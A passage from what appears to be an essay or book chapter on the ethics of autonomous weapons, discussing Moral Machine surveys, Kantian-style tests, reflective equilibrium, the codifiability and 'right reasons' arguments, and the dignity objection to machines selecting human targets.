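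Noothigattu and colleagues had already turned about 18 million of the comparisons, from 1.3 million people, into a working decision system. Each outcome is a list of features, such as the number of victims, their ages and whether they were crossing legally. The software estimates how much weight each voter gives to every feature, averages the weights over all voters and picks the outcome with the highest total. When there were two options, it picked the same winner as a fuller count of the voters' estimated preferences 98.2% of the time. This accuracy figure doesn't measure how often the system picked the right person to save, and the researchers started from the premise that no agreed principles exist to check that against.

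The results fit poorly with the argument that opinion is evidence of moral truth. People also preferred to save executives over homeless people, though less strongly, and the preference for characters of higher social status was stronger in countries with more economic inequality. If respondents were detecting a truth about whose life matters more, it would be odd for their answers to depend on the income distribution around them. More likely, as Awad and colleagues suggest, living with inequality affects people's moral preferences, and a larger sample cannot remove a shared influence like that.

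The argument from democratic authority also has problems. The website's visitors chose to take part, and they were probably more like the technology enthusiasts who might buy a driverless car than like any country's voters. In 2017, a German government ethics commission said that cars must not distinguish between people by age, which conflicts with one of the website's strongest results, the preference for saving the young. A relativist could accept this disagreement, but would also need different cars for different places. Awad and colleagues found three large clusters of countries, and this preference was much weaker in the one that includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia.

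Awad and colleagues do not infer that the majority is right, and they write that public preferences should not necessarily decide policy. They say manufacturers need to know these preferences because people may refuse to buy cars programmed to act in ways they find repugnant. That is a sensible reason to survey customers, but it doesn't apply to weapons, because the people a drone may strike are not its customers.

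Kim and colleagues object that the website's designers did not ask about race or ethnicity, presumably because they did not want a car that acted on racial prejudice. That was an ethical choice, and it could not have come from the votes. The omission makes the results incomplete as a description of what people prefer. The results are also unreliable as ethics, because the designers included other preferences without asking whether those were any more defensible.

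### A Moral Machine for weapons

Verdiesen wrote her master's thesis with the MIT group that built the Moral Machine, and it includes a design for a version about weapons. Visitors would see two pictures of a drone protecting a convoy and pick the more morally acceptable one. The pictures would differ in only one of six respects:

| Variable | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Weapon | Human-operated or autonomous drone |
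| Location | Desert or village |
| Bystanders | Man, woman or child |
| Number of bystanders | One to five |
| Outcome | With or without collateral damage |
| Mission | Defend against a direct threat, or attack vehicles on a target list |

She wanted to begin with a small, password-protected experiment and open it to everyone later. Her version would not let visitors design their own dilemmas, as the original website does, because she feared that people would create scenes that target Muslims or women. She wanted to run the study worldwide partly because Western viewpoints dominate the debate about these weapons. She estimated that the website would take at least six months to build and the study another year to run.

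Changing one thing at a time makes each answer easy to interpret, but it leaves out the decisions that a specification has to settle. Almost everyone will prefer one dead bystander to five. A designer needs to know whether to risk two bystanders to stop an attack that might kill four soldiers, and pairs of pictures that differ in only one way can't test that trade-off. The pictures also leave no uncertainty about who the drone is attacking.

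The question about bystanders could do harm, because if visitors would rather a man died than a woman or a child, a designer might give men's lives a lower weight. The laws of war forbid deliberate attacks on civilian men as well as on civilian children, and men of fighting age are already the people a weapon is most likely to misidentify as fighters. The preference shouldn't become a rule, though it would be worth studying as a possible bias in the people who set the rules.

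Visitors would also see how others had answered and then judge the scenes again. Someone who thinks the public is entitled to decide could welcome this as a small step towards deliberation. Someone who relies on Condorcet's theorem would see a risk, because visitors may move towards the majority without learning anything new about the case. The researchers would therefore have to decide why they want people's opinions before they build the website.

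### Principles first, observation second

Kim and colleagues instead propose deriving principles from ethical reasoning and using observation only to establish facts. Their three tests all start from the idea that if a reason justifies an act for one person, it must justify that act for anyone in the same position.

The generalization test asks whether a plan would still work if everyone with the same reasons followed it. In simplified notation, a plan to do *A* for reasons *C* passes if agent *a* can rationally believe that this is possible:

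∀*x* (*C*(*x*) ⇒ *A*(*x*)) and *C*(*a*) and *A*(*a*)

The first part means that everyone who has the reasons acts on them. The other two mean that *a* still has the reasons and acts. Kim and colleagues give the example of an ambulance driver who uses the siren on every trip because it saves time. If all ambulances did this, other drivers would ignore sirens, which would no longer save time, so the plan fails.

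An invented military case works the same way. An army paints its attack drones to look like medical drones so that enemy soldiers will let them come close. If every army did this, soldiers would shoot at anything with medical markings, and the disguise would stop working. Researchers could ask soldiers how they would react, but the answers would only help to establish whether soldiers would still trust the markings. Even if most soldiers approved of the disguise, their approval would not make it right.

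Under the autonomy test, an agent may not adopt a plan that it has to believe is incompatible with other people's ethical plans, unless they have given informed consent. Killing someone is incompatible with nearly all of that person's plans. Stopping a person's unethical plan doesn't count as a violation, so the test can permit attacking a crew that is about to fire on a town. The utility test requires the agent to choose, from the actions that pass the other two tests, one that it can rationally believe will produce the most total benefit.

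The autonomy test can permit actions that will probably harm someone. In one of the examples, a driver must brake hard for a pedestrian although another car is close behind. Braking passes the test because the second driver could escape injury, even if that is improbable. By the same reasoning, a strike with a 90% chance of killing a bystander could pass, since the bystander might survive. Only the utility test could then rule out the strike, and the strike would pass that test too if its expected benefit were large enough. A designer who used these tests for a weapon would need to add a limit on risk.

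Kim and colleagues are right that a survey result alone can't establish a principle. Their argument that opinion can be confined to supplying facts is less successful. They say they don't try to defend their duty-based approach in detail, and many utilitarians and virtue ethicists would reject it. Philosophers often choose between such theories by asking whether each theory's verdicts on particular cases are believable, which means relying on the kind of judgements that surveys collect.

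### Ethicists and officers as moral experts

If ordinary people's judgements are unreliable, a designer could ask ethicists instead. Susan and Michael Anderson built a program called GenEth that derives general principles from ethicists' verdicts on particular cases. They followed the philosopher W. D. Ross, who thought the moral convictions of thoughtful and well-educated people are the data of ethics, just as observations are the data of science.

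Kim and colleagues doubt that ethicists' verdicts are accurate enough to show what a weapon ought to do. Ethicists often disagree, and irrelevant details of a situation can change people's moral intuitions. Research has also found that professional ethicists' intuitions don't differ much from other people's. Testing whether ethicists are right more often than other people would require a list of correct answers, and anyone who had that list could give it directly to the designer.

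The same problem affects attempts to give experts extra votes. The best voting rule for independent judges gives each a weight proportional to log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the judge's probability of being right. Someone who is right 80% of the time should count about 3.4 times as much as someone who is right 60% of the time. A researcher can measure *p* for judges identifying vehicles in photographs, but nobody can measure it for judges deciding how many bystanders' lives destroying a vehicle is worth.

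Officers do know things that the public doesn't, such as how often reports from the field are wrong, what a commander can do in thirty seconds and which alternatives to a strike are realistic. Military lawyers know what the rules require. Ethicists are good at noticing when someone has treated two similar cases differently or when an argument depends on an unstated assumption. Designers should use all of this expertise, but none of it gives the expert special authority on how to weigh a soldier's life against a villager's. Officers from the same academy have also had the same training, so agreement among 50 of them may be much weaker evidence than agreement among 50 people who judged independently.

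### The people at risk

The participants in nearly all the studies of weapons lived in countries that would own such weapons, which weakens every defence of relying on opinion. Participants who expect the weapon to protect them share an interest that may bias their judgement, and a larger sample from the same countries would share it too. The democratic argument is weakened further, because voters can bind themselves but can't consent to risk on behalf of people in another country. If citizens are entitled to decide because the weapon affects them, the people abroad whom it may kill have at least as good a claim.

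Giving the villagers votes would not be enough. If 2,000 of them joined a poll of a million citizens, they would make up about 0.2% of the total, and their answers would change the result only if it was extremely close. The people at risk also want different things. In the hypothetical case of the truck beside the apartment block, the residents have reason to want the drone to hold fire, and the people in the nearby town have reason to want it to shoot. Both groups are civilians and may be foreign to the army that owns the drone.

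Fixed protections would help the villagers more than votes, since no majority could remove them. The prohibitions in Arkin's ethical governor are fixed in this way. Researchers could also interview people who have lived under drones in earlier wars. They know things a distant respondent would have to guess, such as how a farmer carries his tools or why a crowd gathers after dark. A designer could then judge an objection on its merits, even if few people raised it.

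### Adjusting judgements and principles together

Reflective equilibrium, a method that John Rawls made famous, uses both theory and opinion without treating either as final. A person starts with considered judgements, which are moral judgements made calmly, with good information and without a personal stake in the answer. She looks for principles that explain them. When a principle and a judgement conflict, she revises whichever she has less reason to believe, then tests the result on new cases. She reaches equilibrium when her principles, her judgements and what she knows about the world fit together, though a new case may require further revision.

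The truck beside the apartment block shows how this could work for a weapon. A strike would kill an expected three residents, plus two workmen if the truck is not a launcher, and holding fire would cost eight lives in the town if it is. A panel that starts with the principle of minimising expected civilian deaths gets the utilitarian's threshold of 50%. Its members think that this is far too low, and when they ask themselves why, they find that they consider killing someone worse than failing to save someone. They decide that each death the drone causes should count twice. If *p* is the probability of a launcher, the drone now fires only when

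2 × (3 + 2(1 − *p*)) < 8*p*

which means when *p* is above about 83%. Here a judgement has changed the principle.

The panel then tries the new principle on a truck in an open field, where a strike would kill one shepherd instead of three residents. The threshold falls back to 50%, so the drone could attack a vehicle that is as likely to contain workmen as fighters. The panel finds this unacceptable too. Because the laws of war count anyone whose status is in doubt as a civilian, it adds a minimum confidence of 90%, whatever the other numbers are.

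The panel has trusted its judgements so far, but the next case gives it reason to doubt one. Some members feel that the deaths of foreign residents and workmen should count half as much as those of the townspeople, who are their fellow citizens. At 95% confidence, the drone could then kill up to seven residents to protect the town, instead of at most three. Someone asks these members to imagine an enemy drone above their own street that follows the same rule and kills seven of their neighbours to save eight enemy citizens. If they would call that an outrage, they have to give up the discount or explain the difference. They might answer that an army has a special duty to protect its own people. That could justify spending more or accepting more risk to rescue them, but it is much harder to see why foreigners' deaths should count for less when the army is the one killing them. If the members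 then drop the discount, a poll taken before the discussion would have recorded an opinion they no longer hold.

A well-known weakness of the method is that a consistent set of beliefs can still be wrong. A panel of like-minded officers could make its prejudices fully consistent with one another. Members who have lived under the threat of drone attack make this less likely, because they bring judgements that the rest of the panel has to account for. Survey respondents' written reasons can also help, since they may include a case or an objection that nobody on the panel had thought of.

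Careful people may also reach different equilibria. A member who counts each death the drone causes three times instead of twice will never approve the strike on the truck, even at full certainty, because 3 × 3 is more than 8. Someone who accepts a strict duty never to knowingly kill innocent people will reject it whatever the numbers are. If the panel has heard the arguments and still can't choose between a weight of two and a weight of three, a legislature has a reasonable claim to make the choice, since both positions have survived criticism. It would have no authority to bring back the discount for foreigners.

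## The objection that moral judgement cannot be written down

Even a panel that carefully adjusts its principles and judgements to each other will leave some cases out, and a drone will eventually meet one. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, argue that no list of rules can capture moral judgement, so more work by the panel would not solve this. They add that a weapon would be objectionable even if its every strike were permissible, because it could not act for the right reasons. They wanted objections that better technology would not remove, unlike the worry that a weapon will misidentify farmers, which better sensors might remove.

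### The argument about rules

A blog post by the legal scholar John Danaher, Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), sets out the first argument in three steps:

1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable, meaning that people can reduce it to a complete list of principles.
2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. Therefore an autonomous weapon cannot exercise moral judgement.

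The claim that moral judgement cannot be written down is an objection to autonomous weapons only if combined with a further premise from the just war tradition, that whoever decides to kill in war must be capable of moral judgement.

Purves and colleagues mostly assume the first premise, since programmers give computers step-by-step instructions. They cite the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who held that such instructions could never reproduce the tacit knowledge people use to make decisions.

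They draw on John McDowell for the second premise. He thought that however subtle a moral code was, cases would turn up where "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". Jonathan Dancy goes further and denies that moral judgement relies on general principles at all. Even philosophers who believe in principles often say that applying them takes judgement. A rule against cruelty, for instance, is useless to someone who can't tell which acts are cruel.

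MacIntosh (2017) disagrees with this view of morality, arguing that law and morality are similar in structure to automata and that people should therefore automate the making and enforcement of law as far as possible.

### A boy carrying ammunition

In an invented case that illustrates the dispute, a machine gun in a farmyard has trapped soldiers behind a wall. A boy of about ten runs ammunition belts from a cellar to the gun, and a man in the cellar doorway hits him when he slows down. An autonomous drone overhead could stop the supply by killing the boy.

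Civilians lose their legal protection while they take a direct part in the fighting, and a child who carries ammunition to a gun in action is probably taking a direct part. A drone that followed only the law might therefore fire at the child. Most soldiers would look for almost any other way to stop the gun. *The ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2017) similarly describes a commander who may decide against a strike even after finding it proportionate.

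A programmer could add the rule "never target a child", which gives the right answer here. But if the fighters force a woman with a severe learning disability to carry the belts instead, the rule doesn't protect her, even though the reason for it applies to her too. "Never target anyone who is acting under force" would protect them both, but it would also protect most conscripts, and so perhaps most of the enemy army. The programmer then has to specify which kinds of force count, and each new version of the rule contains another word that takes judgement to apply.

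This shows that short lists fail, but not that every list must. A specification also doesn't have to capture moral judgement to be useful, because it can err towards holding fire, as the ethical governor does near churches. A drone that never fires at anyone who might be a child will sometimes let soldiers die when it could have saved them, and enemy commanders who learn of the rule will have a reason to use more children. An army could accept these drawbacks and leave the hard cases to people.

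Some of the worst mistakes in war also involve no subtle moral question. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* discusses the 2015 attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and points out that the rules loaded into a weapon like Arkin's would typically include the coordinates of hospitals, where it may not fire. The argument about rules is therefore much stronger against a drone that must decide alone whether to shoot the boy than against one with a list of places to avoid.

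### Whether learning from examples avoids the problem

Danaher objects that the first premise ignores machine learning, in which a system works out its own principles from a large set of cases, so nobody has to write them down. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* likewise calls it outdated to think that robots only follow rules their programmers gave them. Danaher's objection has become stronger since 2015. In DARPA's triage research, language models applied a written definition of fairness to scenarios without anyone breaking the definition down into rules.

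So the first premise is probably false as it stands, but learning from examples also has difficulties. The boy's case is rare, so a system will see few like it. If 20 of 100,000 training scenes show children carrying ammunition, a system that gets only those 20 wrong is still right on 99.98% of the scenes. Somebody also has to label the scenes, and the labels will contain that person's moral mistakes.

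A learned system is also harder to check against a value specification, because nobody can look up what it will do about the woman in the farmyard. Evaluators can still present her case to the system and compare its answer with the judgement of people who have thought about the case. People often recognise a wrong answer even when they can't state the rule it breaks. A collection of hard cases could therefore partly replace a written specification, although it would not cover cases nobody had imagined.

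### Making the remaining failures acceptable

van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, reach a similar conclusion about robots in general, especially robots that keep learning after they leave the laboratory. They consider building machines that are moral agents themselves. They think this unrealistic, partly because it might require artificial consciousness, and such machines might not share human values anyway. The alternative is to encode human values in a machine, which faces four challenges:

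- **Authority:** not everyone can take part in choosing the values, so someone needs a legitimate claim to choose for the rest.
- **Selection:** a short list of values leaves a lot to interpretation, and a long one may contain conflicts.
- **Change:** people's values may change after designers have encoded them.
- **Technical realisation:** designers may be unable to encode values with all their background assumptions and exceptions.

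The boy carrying ammunition belongs under the last of these. van Lier and colleagues conclude that complete alignment, a perfect match between what a system does and what people value, is impossible in theory and in practice. The four challenges don't quite prove that. They do make it very likely that some failures will remain, which is all the rest of the argument needs. (Eckersley's theorem offers a stricter proof, but only for people who hold particular moral commitments.)

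Van Lier and colleagues ask when the remaining failures are acceptable, rather than only trying to make alignment as close as possible. They compare the problem to a playground, where children will fall whatever the designer does, but the designer can keep the falls short and the ground soft. The remaining risk must meet three conditions. It must be limited, given how severe and reversible the harm is and how vulnerable the people exposed to it are. It must be justified, which depends on who bears it and who had the power to accept it. And people must be able to revise the assessment later.

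To meet these conditions, they propose introducing robots in four stages. Developers first establish what the robot can and can't do. Experts then decide where it may operate, and can adapt the surroundings to its weaknesses. Next, an organisation such as a hospital tries it under supervision, and individuals get it last. People live safely with dogs similarly, by knowing roughly what a dog might do, without expecting it to share their values.

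The second stage suggests a good way to handle the problem of the boy: keep the weapon away from places where he might be. A gun that shoots down missiles over open sea doesn't need a theory of coercion. The approach works much less well for a drone above a village. The third stage relies on trial and error among people whose well-being comes first, but a weapon's errors would harm people outside the organisation, who can't withdraw from the trial and some of whom would be its intended targets.

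van Lier and colleagues add that a low probability doesn't make an irreversible harm acceptable. Read strictly, that would rule out nearly all lethal weapons, including those that people operate, so an army using this approach would need a separate account of when killing is justified.

### Acting for the right reasons

The second argument of Purves and colleagues grants that engineers might one day build a weapon that only ever makes permissible strikes. It goes as follows:

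1. Whoever kills in war ought to do so for the right reasons, as Augustine and Aquinas taught.
2. Acting for a reason takes mental states, such as beliefs and desires.
3. Autonomous weapons don't have these mental states.
4. Therefore they cannot kill for the right reasons, which counts against using them.

Purves and colleagues' main example is a soldier who hates an ethnic group and enlists because the enemy army belongs to it. His country is fighting in self-defence, and he obeys every rule about whom he may kill. Many people still find something wrong with what he does, and would find it worse if his government recruited such men as a policy. They also imagine a sociopathic soldier who follows the rules but is unmoved by moral reasons. An autonomous weapon is more like this second soldier, since neither feels hatred.

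The third premise depends on an unsettled question about minds. Semler (2025) lists several arguments that AI is not a moral agent because it lacks consciousness, and cites Purves and colleagues for the view that moral judgement needs conscious experience. Danaher thinks it unwise to claim that something is impossible in principle for AI, because such claims have tended to turn out false.

Even if the premise is true, part of the unease about the racist soldier is a reasonable fear of what he would do if nobody were watching, since his reasons are evidence of how he will act. Testers can examine a weapon's conduct directly by running it through thousands of scenes in which breaking the rules would go unnoticed. The rest of the unease is a judgement about the soldier's character. Many philosophers think that bad motives make a person worse without making an otherwise permissible act wrong,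 and on their view the argument does not show that the weapon's strikes are wrong.

The reasons behind a decision also have to be weighed against its results. In Danaher's example, a human soldier with sound moral judgement picks a morally inappropriate target 20% of the time because he is slow and misreads the scene, while a machine that understands nothing does so 5% of the time. Over 100 attacks, choosing the soldier means 15 more wrongful attacks, which would be hard to justify to the victims' families by citing his good intentions.

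Purves and colleagues accept much of this. They distinguish mistakes about the facts, mistakes in carrying out a decision and moral mistakes, and they expect machines to make fewer of the first two. They say that their objection could be outweighed if the weapons did significantly better than soldiers. They also concede that a landmine able to tell fighters from civilians would be an improvement on an ordinary one, although only the smarter mine would choose its victims without the right reasons.

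### Replies to the argument about reasons

Published replies have mostly been critical. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, calls the argument unsound. Young (2022), in *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?*, argues that a machine that can't act for the right reasons can't act for the wrong ones either. It may therefore be preferable to real soldiers, who sometimes kill out of hatred, and only ideal soldiers would clearly be better than it.

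Whether Young is right depends on how bad wrong reasons are compared with how good right ones are. Suppose a killing scores 1 if a soldier does it for the right reasons, −*k* if he does it for the wrong ones, and zero if a machine does it. If 80% of soldiers' killings are for the right reasons and the rest are for the wrong ones, the soldiers' average is 0.8 − 0.2*k*, so the machine does better only if *k* is more than 4. Someone who thinks that good motives only avoid a wrong, and add nothing of value, would prefer the machine as long as any soldier killed out of hatred.

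Purves and Jenkins have since accepted, in a paper with Skerker, that the argument "cuts both ways". That paper, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, offers a different objection based on what soldiers owe each other.

Another reply is that a weapon needs no reasons of its own because people supply them. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022), which opposes a ban, says that machines "inherit their goals from us". Michael Robillard rejects both of the 2015 arguments in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*. He argues that an autonomous weapon makes no real decisions and only carries out conditional orders its designers wrote in advance.

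This works well for some strikes. If a commander sends a drone to destroy a particular rocket launcher, her wish to protect the town explains the strike as fully as it would explain an artillery shot. It works less well for the boy in the farmyard, whom she never considered. A designer may have thought about children who carry ammunition and written a rule for them, in which case the designer's reasons apply. But if a learned system fires because of a pattern that nobody chose, no person's reasons explain why it killed this boy. People's reasons can stand in for the machine's only as far as they foresaw what it would face, so the second argument is strongest where the specification runs out. (Bomber crews also kill people they never considered, though the crew at least chooses the place and the moment.)

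### The dignity objection

Some critics hold that killing someone on a machine's decision wrongs that person, whatever values the machine follows. Amoroso and Tamburrini describe the objection in terms of human dignity, a founding value of the laws of war and of human rights law. On this view, dignity requires that only people decide to take a life.

Sparrow gives a more detailed version in *Robots and respect*, separate from his appeal to public revulsion. Even in war, he argues, a killer must stand in a relationship with the target and acknowledge what makes that person a legitimate target. If a robot makes the choice, nobody has decided that this particular person should die. Sparrow recognises a problem with this argument. A robot without moral agency looks like a tool, so the person who launched it has done the killing, and a robot with full moral agency could itself acknowledge the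 target.

Skerker and colleagues try to repair the objection with the idea of a contract between combatants:

1. Soldiers on each side give up their right not to be attacked by the other side's soldiers. This is why a soldier who kills an enemy within the rules does not wrong him.
2. People can give up such a right only to someone capable of having duties, which takes an understanding of what a human life is worth.
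3. A machine has no life of its own to lose and no projects it cares about, so it lacks this understanding.
4. The commander can't pass her permission on to the machine, just as an accountant who may read a client's papers can't send them to another firm.

It follows that every person an autonomous weapon selects is an illegitimate target, even an armed enemy soldier. The contract also avoids the problem of soldiers with bad motives, because it requires only the capacity to act for moral reasons. It distinguishes autonomous weapons from long-range missiles, since an officer on a submarine still chooses what the missile hits. Skerker and colleagues also use the contract against Robillard. They say that if the designers were the real attackers, the enemy could lawfully target an elderly engineer who had retired years before.

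The contract does not cover the boy in the farmyard. Children are too immature to be parties to it, so he has given up no rights. A human soldier who shot him would need some other justification, such as defending the people the gun is about to kill. But if defending others can justify killing someone who never gave up any right, it might also justify using a machine to stop a crew from firing rockets at a town. Skerker and colleagues also leave aside how the contract applies to conscripts, who make up a large part of many armies.

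Other replies concern what respect requires. Two of the three philosophers had earlier argued that a weapon much better at sparing civilians could show more respect than ordinary warfare does. They also pointed out that weapons such as poison gas and napalm are condemned for causing needless suffering, which an autonomous weapon need not do. MacIntosh thinks deploying a robot is not very different ethically from deploying a soldier, because in both cases the commander relies on an agent she doesn't directly control. *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* (2024) calls the premises of the duty-based arguments dubious and says supporters of a ban have yet to make their case.

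Surveys can't show which of these views is right. In the Dutch experiments, defence staff associated the autonomous drone with less respect for dignity and civilians did not, but neither result shows whether using the drone wrongs anyone.

### Why the dignity objection leads to a ban

If the objection is sound, improving the specification doesn't help. Better rules change whom the weapon attacks and how often it makes mistakes, but the objection is to a machine choosing at all. A drone that never harmed a civilian would still wrong every enemy soldier it selected. Only requiring a person to choose each human target would satisfy the objection, and a weapon built that way is no longer autonomous when it attacks people.

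Amoroso and Tamburrini draw roughly this line. They consider overall consequences only where no duty or right applies. They would prohibit autonomy in lethal weapons but allow it in some defensive systems that attack objects, such as Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets. South Korea's Super aEgis II, a fixed gun that guards the border with the North, has two modes. In one it tracks intruders and waits for an operator's command to fire, and in the other it can fire without a command. Only the first mode would be acceptable under their model, so whether the gun complied with a ban might depend on which mode it was set to.

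A complete ban requires the wrong to be serious enough to outweigh any lives the weapons might save. Skerker and colleagues object to the weapons but leave open whether good consequences could override their objection. One can therefore accept that autonomous weapons wrong their targets and still think that an army should use them to prevent a massacre.

Galliott, Cappuccio and Wyatt, in *Taming the Killer Robot*, also have practical reasons for opposing a pre-emptive ban. They argue that it would delay weapons that might reduce casualties, hold back research into making AI trustworthy, and hinder agreement on standards. They also think it would push development into secret programmes, since armies could disguise autonomous software as civilian technology or add it to weapons that people normally operate. The problems with enforcing a ban are serious, but they don't answer the dignity objection,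 because a state that finds a practice wrong has a reason to give it up even if others cheat. The paper proposes 11 ethical principles instead of a ban, but secret programmes could evade those too.

### Whether consultation makes the weapons look legitimate

People who accept the dignity objection may also object to the surveys and panels that help to specify these weapons, because participants are asked which safeguards a drone should have without being asked whether it should exist. The Australian survey is the clearest example, since respondents who chose no features still got an autonomous bomber. A defence ministry could then announce that almost 2,000 citizens had helped to design it. Experts on the Dutch panel could rank "none of the options is acceptable", but they were never asked separately whether the weapon should exist.

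van Lier and colleagues make a distinction that applies here, between a technology that people accept and one that is ethically acceptable. People may accept a technology because they lack information or have no realistic alternative. A participant who picks the least bad drone from a fixed list has accepted it only in this sense.

The usual reply is that armies will build the weapons anyway, so it is better to influence them. The Conversation's *AI researchers should not retreat from battlefield robots* urges researchers to engage with the weapons "head-on", partly to make them behave more ethically. The reply has some force, because several countries already have weapons that select their own targets. But governments have given up weapons they could easily build. Most countries joined the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines, although several of Russia's neighbours have recently decided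 to leave it. And even if some army is certain to build an autonomous drone, it doesn't follow that any particular army will build a particular drone, or use it as widely without public support.

The reply also assumes that taking part does more to improve the weapons than to spread them. Nobody has measured either effect, but if consultation cut wrongful deaths per mission by 20% and the approval it seems to confer led to 25% more missions, the total would stay the same (0.8 × 1.25 = 1).

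People can take part without approving of the weapon. A doctor can treat the wounded in a war she opposes, and an opponent of autonomous weapons can, without contradiction, help write a rule that protects children from them. Researchers can make this easier by asking first whether the weapon should exist, offering an option to build nothing, and publishing the number of people who chose that option next to the results on design. They could also let participants add a written dissent that the ministry must publish whenever it cites the study. If the ministry refused these terms, opponents would have a good reason not to take part.
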